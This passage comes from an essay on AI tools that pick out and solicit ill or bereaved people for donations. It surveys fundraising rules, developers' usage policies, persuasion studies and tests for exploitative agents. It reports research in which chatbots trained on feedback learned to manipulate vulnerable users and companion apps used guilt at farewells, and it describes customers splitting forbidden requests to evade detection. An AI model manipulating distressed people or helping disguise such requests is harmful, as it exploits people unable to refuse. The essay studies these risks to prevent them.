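Some vendors will refuse to list their model's inputs because they consider the list a trade secret. The hospital can offer to keep it confidential, but it can't check whether the model complies with HIPAA without knowing which fields the model uses. If the vendor still refuses, the hospital should buy something else.

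English law already requires something similar when a charity pays a company to ask for donations. According to the Fundraising Regulator, the contract must set out how the company will protect vulnerable people from undue pressure, and how the charity will monitor it. A firm that only supplies scores may fall outside this law, but an AI agent that asks people for money looks much closer to the fundraisers the law was written for.

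### What fundraising bodies recommend

The best-known guidance written for this technology is the Fundraising.AI framework, which UK Fundraising (2023) described at its launch as ten tenets for responsible AI. Nathan Chappell, who co-founded the group, also co-invented GOBEL's gratitude model, so he understands these systems unusually well and has an interest in their success.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Getting AI Right* (2025), by one of the group's founders, lists the framework's subjects, which include privacy, bias, accountability and legal compliance. It recommends tools that respond to donors' behaviour in real time "without relying on intrusive or manipulative tactics", but it doesn't mention illness or grief, or explain how to recognise such tactics. A system that rescores patients every night also responds in real time, so a vendor could cite this advice to defend the practice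 that most needs a limit.

The American code for fundraisers has a similar gap. It covers honesty, privacy and pay, but not AI, the timing of requests or donors in vulnerable circumstances. Apra, the association for staff who research potential donors, has an *Ethics in AI for Fundraising Toolkit* that identifies vendors' ethics and continual human review as concerns, but only members can read it.

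The British guidance is more useful because it connects AI to rules about vulnerable donors that charities already have to follow. James writes for the regulator, in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising*, that trustees are ultimately accountable for how their charity uses AI. A survey James cites found that 76 percent of charities used AI in 2025, up from 61 percent a year earlier. Under the guidance, charities should monitor and audit chatbots and other tools that work without immediate human oversight, and keep records of their checks where the risk justifies it. But the guidance doesn't include a test like the selection audit or specify what result should stop a campaign.

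Charities may not be able to rely on consultants' advice about AI. Winyard warns in *Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance* that the regulator may have no authority over the people who give this advice, and that the advice can conflict with the regulator's code.

American hospitals could apply their controls on clinical AI to fundraising. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have published voluntary guidance on AI in healthcare. According to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, the guidance covers governance, transparency, bias and the reporting of safety events. A hospital with a committee to follow this guidance could have the committee review its donor model too, and could treat a fundraising letter to a newly bereaved family as a reportable event.

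### Evidence that the controls work

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these controls reduces the number of vulnerable people a hospital approaches, or the distress its appeals cause. Sharma's results are encouraging, but they come from data about other subjects and measure what a field reveals, not the effects on people.

A hospital could test some of the controls without putting anyone at risk. It would choose patients whose waiting periods had ended, send a random half of them a letter explaining why they received it, and send the other half the usual letter. It would then compare gifts, complaints, opt-outs and refunds between the two groups.

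Such a test needs a lot of letters because few people complain. If the explanation halved the complaint rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, the hospital would need about 9,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 2,000 letters a month, that would take more than nine months, so several hospitals would do better to run the test together.

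## What AI developers should refuse, restrict and test

A hospital's waiting periods and audits bind only that hospital. The company whose language model drafts the letters can set terms for all its customers, who may number in the thousands. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish such terms, but none of them names illness or grief as a vulnerability that customers must not exploit.

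### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have the broadest wording. Customers may not use its services to manipulate people or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities", and the policy doesn't limit which vulnerabilities count, so it easily covers a widow's grief. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including on the basis of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The EU's ban uses the same categories, but Anthropic's list is open because it starts with "including". Unlike the EU's ban, Anthropic's policy also doesn't require anyone to show significant harm.

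The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* follows the EU ban much more closely. Its rule covers only the vulnerabilities it lists, and only when significant harm is likely. A customer could argue that this allows a carefully timed €30 appeal to a man recovering from surgery. Another clause forbids any use that can harm individuals, but it is too general to settle whether such an appeal is allowed.

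Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids scams and other deception, and the use of personal data without legally required consent, but it has no rule about vulnerability. An honest letter that reaches someone during illness, grief or a crisis may not violate either prohibition.

| Company | Exploiting vulnerability | Manipulation | Profiling | Inferring emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
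| OpenAI | Bans it, without listing vulnerabilities | Bans it | Bans classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Anthropic | Bans deceptive or abusive practices, with an open list | Bans techniques that impair decisions | Bans selling or sharing profiles without people's agreement, if this serves another banned use | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons |
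| Microsoft | Bans it for listed vulnerabilities, if significant harm is likely | Bans deception, and subliminal techniques that cause harm | Bans predictive profiling that leads to unfair or harmful treatment | Bans inferring it from signs such as facial expressions and speech patterns |
| Google | No rule | Bans deception only | Bans tracking people without consent | No rule |

Read literally, OpenAI's rule on profiling would forbid every donor model, including gratitude scores, because these models classify people by their behaviour and traits. It would also forbid a shop's list of its most loyal customers, so OpenAI probably doesn't mean it that way. A vendor that builds on OpenAI's models should still get a written answer from OpenAI on whether the rule covers donor models.

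OpenAI and Anthropic both require human review when AI contributes to important decisions in areas such as housing, credit and medicine, but neither includes fundraising in its list. A landlord who uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to rank tenants must have a qualified person check the result, but a charity apparently doesn't need that check when its AI agent asks a widow for $10,000.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five AI providers and found that their restrictions varied substantially in strictness and detail. A vendor that one provider turns away may therefore find another with looser terms.

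### Rules for how the model behaves

Developers also publish rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". It also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the instructions of the business that builds on the model, and those of the user. Guidelines come last, and businesses and users can override them.

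Whether a vendor can override a rule matters as much as how the rule is worded. If "stop asking for money when someone mentions a death" were only a guideline, a fundraising vendor could switch it off. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified, among other things, how models should relate to teenagers. The notes mention no change concerning illness or grief.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but accepts that firm rules make sense where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Judgement suits a conversation in which a donor mentions her husband's death in passing, while a waiting period works better as a fixed rule. The constitution also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their own interests, even if a business customer asks it to.

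Rules against manipulating users can fail to protect the person being solicited, because the user is whoever is talking to the model. When a fundraiser asks a model to write a letter to a patient, only the fundraiser is the user. If an AI agent emails the patient itself and she replies, she becomes a user too. A rule that protects only users could therefore forbid a sentence in the agent's next email to her but allow the same sentence in the fundraiser's letter. Developers should extend the protection to anyone the model's output is meant to influence.

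Models also break their developers' rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers for how well they followed their developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 percent and GPT-4.1 an average of 79 percent, with lower marks for GPT-4.1 on avoiding political manipulation. Developers have since replaced both models, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. It tests only written rules, so it can't assess how a model follows a rule about bereavement unless the developer has written one.

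### Why a persuasive model raises the stakes

A donor model can identify a frightened patient, but someone still has to persuade her to give. General-purpose AI models are now more persuasive, at least in writing, than people who persuade for a living.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Participants in an online study chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the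 charity.

Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio of more than three to one is less certain than this difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

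The canvassers had to type, though most of their experience was probably in spoken conversation, so the result doesn't show that an AI agent would outperform Myers at Faga's bedside. The sums were also tiny. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation. That does little to help a patient who has already given, because a charity doesn't return a gift when the persuasion wears off.

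The paper's other experiments, on political opinions, suggest where the AI's advantage comes from. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while champion debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner made things up, and a patient on strong painkillers is unlikely to do better.

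Covert persuasion by AI seems to be much less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed some participants' chatbots to argue subtly against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

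Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation moved it 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, hidden persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The result was weak partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned. But the effect was still small among people who did receive the arguments. Those people were also more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to think their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

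These findings are reassuring about politics but less so about solicitation. A fundraising agent raises the subject itself, so its conversations are more like the open conversation that moved people by 21 points. A chatbot that sells memorials to bereaved people wouldn't have to wait for a chance to make its pitch either, because the death would come up in most conversations. But Velez and colleagues paid people to take part in the persuasive conversation, whereas a patient can delete an agent's email.

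Neither experiment selected people because they were ill, bereaved or in crisis, so the results don't show whether such people are easier to persuade. They might be more suggestible, or too preoccupied to read a 294-word message. Researchers couldn't ethically settle this by sending real appeals to people in their first week of grief, so developers will have to set limits without knowing the answer.

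### Four requests to a model

General rules are easier to judge when applied to specific requests. Suppose four business customers each ask a language model for help and describe their purpose honestly.

If a hospital analyst asks for code that scores former patients using only the fields HIPAA permits and applies a 60-day waiting period, the model should help. The hospital can lawfully run such a program, and a refusal might send the analyst to a product with no waiting period. Many patients would dislike having information they gave for their care used this way, but that is a better reason for hospitals to ask permission, or for HHS to change its rule, than for an AI company to block a lawful practice.

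The model should write what the analyst asked for, but also suggest a last-minute suppression check and an audit of who gets selected, because permitted fields can still put the sickest patients first. If the analyst later asks it to set the waiting period to zero for people still in hospital, it should decline.

A company that sells prepaid funeral plans wants to score the people on its marketing list for recent bereavement. Death notices are public, and a widow who has just seen what a funeral costs may want to spare her children the expense. But the plan covers her own funeral, which is probably years away, so she would lose little by hearing about it next year instead. The company gains by reaching her now because her husband's death makes her more likely to buy.

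The model should refuse to build the score. Tasteful wording wouldn't help, because the company would still be choosing her for her grief. The model could instead offer to use the death notices to remove bereaved households from the list for a year, and to write an advert for the general public. OpenAI's policy clearly supports this refusal, and Anthropic's probably does. Microsoft's customer could argue that significant harm was unlikely, and Google's policy gives no obvious reason to refuse if the company obtained the data lawfully.

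If a fundraiser asks a model for a short appeal to read to a patient who is frightened about tomorrow's heart operation, the model should refuse, because the patient depends on the hospital and can't safely say no. The fundraiser may visit her anyway, and a gentle script may be kinder than anything he could improvise, but it might also get more money from someone he shouldn't be asking. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation study rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so a kind tone is part of what the model would contribute.

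Promising the patient that her care doesn't depend on giving wouldn't solve the problem, because she can't check that before the operation. The model should refuse openly instead of writing a deliberately weak appeal, which would deceive the fundraiser. It can offer to draft a letter to send after the waiting period. If the patient has asked how to donate, it can write a plain answer with the foundation's contact details.

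The last request comes from a hospital's care team, which wants to search nurses' notes for distressed patients and offer them support. The model should help with this more readily than with the other three, because missing a distressed patient could lead to serious harm. The main argument for refusing is that an unscrupulous fundraiser would want the list. The hospital can deal with this by letting only the care team open it. A clinician should decide what to do about each person, and the hospital should delete the list when it is no longer needed.

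Anthropic's exception for medical reasons would cover the care team. If the model assessed patients' mental health, a qualified person would have to review its assessments before anyone relied on them, and patients would have to know that AI was involved. Microsoft's rule has no medical exception, so it would probably prohibit a tool that detects despair in a patient's voice, though perhaps not one that analyzes notes. Google has no rule on inferring emotions, so its policy doesn't distinguish between a care team and a funeral company looking for distressed people.

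The funeral company and the care team might need very similar software. They differ in who will use the result and why, and a model usually can't verify either. The developer can still have the model prompt users to state their purpose when it is unclear, and can make a false answer a breach of contract.

Some people will object that AI companies shouldn't decide who may ask whom for money. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. This is a good reason to keep refusals narrow and publish the rules behind them. A refusal should depend on the condition of the person being approached and their ability to say no, not on the developer's opinion of the charity.

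### Safeguards in the product

Topic filters for adverts in AI assistants can miss a bereavement once the user changes the subject. A developer could stop showing a widow adverts for a month after she mentions her spouse's death, whatever she talks about next. The system would have to store something about her, but this could be just the date on which adverts may resume, without the reason. If the system wrongly treats a novelist's question about funerals as a sign of bereavement, the novelist only sees fewer adverts.

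AI developers may already have much of the technology needed to detect when a user is vulnerable. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT shows users in distress local crisis services and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust. OpenAI treats this as a way to prevent self-harm. Developers could use the same detection to switch off adverts, though it would need to recognise ordinary grief as well as danger.

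Agents that contact people need stricter limits. Anthropic requires any agent that communicates with the public to disclose that it is AI. Microsoft requires customers to give people adequate controls to monitor autonomous systems and intervene. Both rules are sensible, but an agent could follow them and still send a widow five appeals in a week.

A developer that sells a fundraising agent could build in these limits:

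- The agent can't contact anyone until the customer has supplied an earliest contact date.
- If someone mentions a death, a serious illness or a crisis, the agent stops asking for money and tells a member of staff.
- After two messages without a reply, it stops.
- It keeps its messages to about the length a person would write.
- Customers can make these limits stricter but can't remove them.

The limit on length is the most speculative. Hackenburg and colleagues found that shorter, slower messages made AI less persuasive about politics, but they didn't test this with donations. Trying the limit would cost a charity little, and short messages are easier for a tired person to read. A developer that supplies only the underlying model can't enforce all these limits, because it may not know when a patient left hospital. It could still require the limits in its contracts with companies that build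 fundraising agents.

### Testing for exploitation of distress

A developer can test an agent with pairs of invented conversations that differ in only one detail. In one version the donor writes "my husband died last week", and in the other "my husband retired last week". The tester runs each version many times and compares how often the agent goes on to ask for money:

*gap* = P(asks | died) − P(asks | retired)

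A positive gap means that the agent asks more often when the donor is grieving, which should stop the product's release. A gap of zero is also unacceptable, because it means that the news makes no difference. Even a large negative gap isn't enough to pass. If the agent asks 60 percent of the newly retired couples and 20 percent of the widows, the gap is −40 points, but one widow in five still gets a request. The developer should therefore set a separate limit of zero on requests after a bereavement.

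A test with no failures is reassuring only if it covers enough conversations. If the agent makes no requests in 500 conversations about a death, the true rate of requests could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the agent's customers have 150,000 donors in total, and 1 percent of those donors mention a bereavement during the year, about nine of those 1,500 people would receive a request at that rate. A hard stop in the software, outside the language model, would catch some of the cases the model misses.

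The test should also look for less direct pressure. The agent might tell the widow how much her husband's nurses need new equipment without asking for money, or suggest talking again on Friday. Testers should read whole conversations and include donors who hint at their situation, for example by writing "it's just me now".

Average test results can hide harm to the people who most need protection. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A fundraising agent that learns from gifts could learn to target vulnerable donors in a similar way. Its developer should repeat the tests after every round of training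 and report the results for grieving or frightened donors separately.

Another useful test is to say goodbye to the system and see how it responds. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The apps answered more than a third of the farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with US adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

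Those experiments didn't focus on people in crisis, and a person loses less by staying in a chat than by making a donation. But lonely and bereaved people are an obvious market for companion apps, and a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep them talking. One of the six apps was designed for users' wellbeing and showed none of these tactics, so a companion doesn't need them to function. A tester could have an invented donor tell a fundraising agent "I'd like to stop now" and count any reply that does more than confirm the request and say goodbye.

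Outsiders can run many of these tests too. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can send it the same messages over time and look for changes. This works less well for solicitation, where the harm may lie in the timing rather than the wording. Auditors would need the deployer's records of when it contacted people and why.

### Where developers' rules run out

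A developer can't enforce a usage policy on a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers. These open-weight models can also be persuasive. In a separate experiment, Velez and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in openly persuasive conversations about basic income. DeepSeek shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. Both effects were large, so a company that Anthropic refused could use DeepSeek for much of the same persuasion.

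Choosing whom to approach may not require a language model, since anyone can download PhilanthroPy's code for scoring donors. Refusals by the big developers would still have some effect, because many hospitals and charities buy finished products from vendors that rely on those developers. Losing access would force a vendor to rebuild its product, which may be enough to make it accept a waiting period.

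Customers can also split a forbidden request into harmless parts. The funeral company might ask for code that matches two lists of names, then for a formula that gives more weight to recent dates, and finally for a warm letter about planning ahead. If the company labels the column of death dates "event_3", no single request mentions bereavement.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes scammers using AI in three stages: "the ping", a cold contact; "the zing", which stirs up emotion; and "the sting", which takes the money. An honest hospital fundraiser's friendly visit, moving story and request for money follow the same order. Developers can look for patterns across a customer's requests, though this means monitoring customers more closely. If a customer divides the work between two AI companies, neither developer can see the whole pattern, so the deployer's own audit has to catch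 it.

A developer's own business interests may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Usage policies restrict customers, but a company that sells adverts in its assistant also decides which conversations can carry them. It can change its advertising rules without anyone else's agreement, as OpenAI has done repeatedly. A developer that doesn't sell adverts can also have a conflict of interest, since long conversations can bring in more money if customers pay by the amount of text.

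An AI developer that shows adverts could publish how often its systems show them to people who have recently mentioned a death or serious illness, and let independent auditors check the figure using test accounts. It could also exclude revenue from these adverts when calculating staff bonuses. If it won't do either, buyers and regulators have little reason to rely on its promise to protect people in distress.
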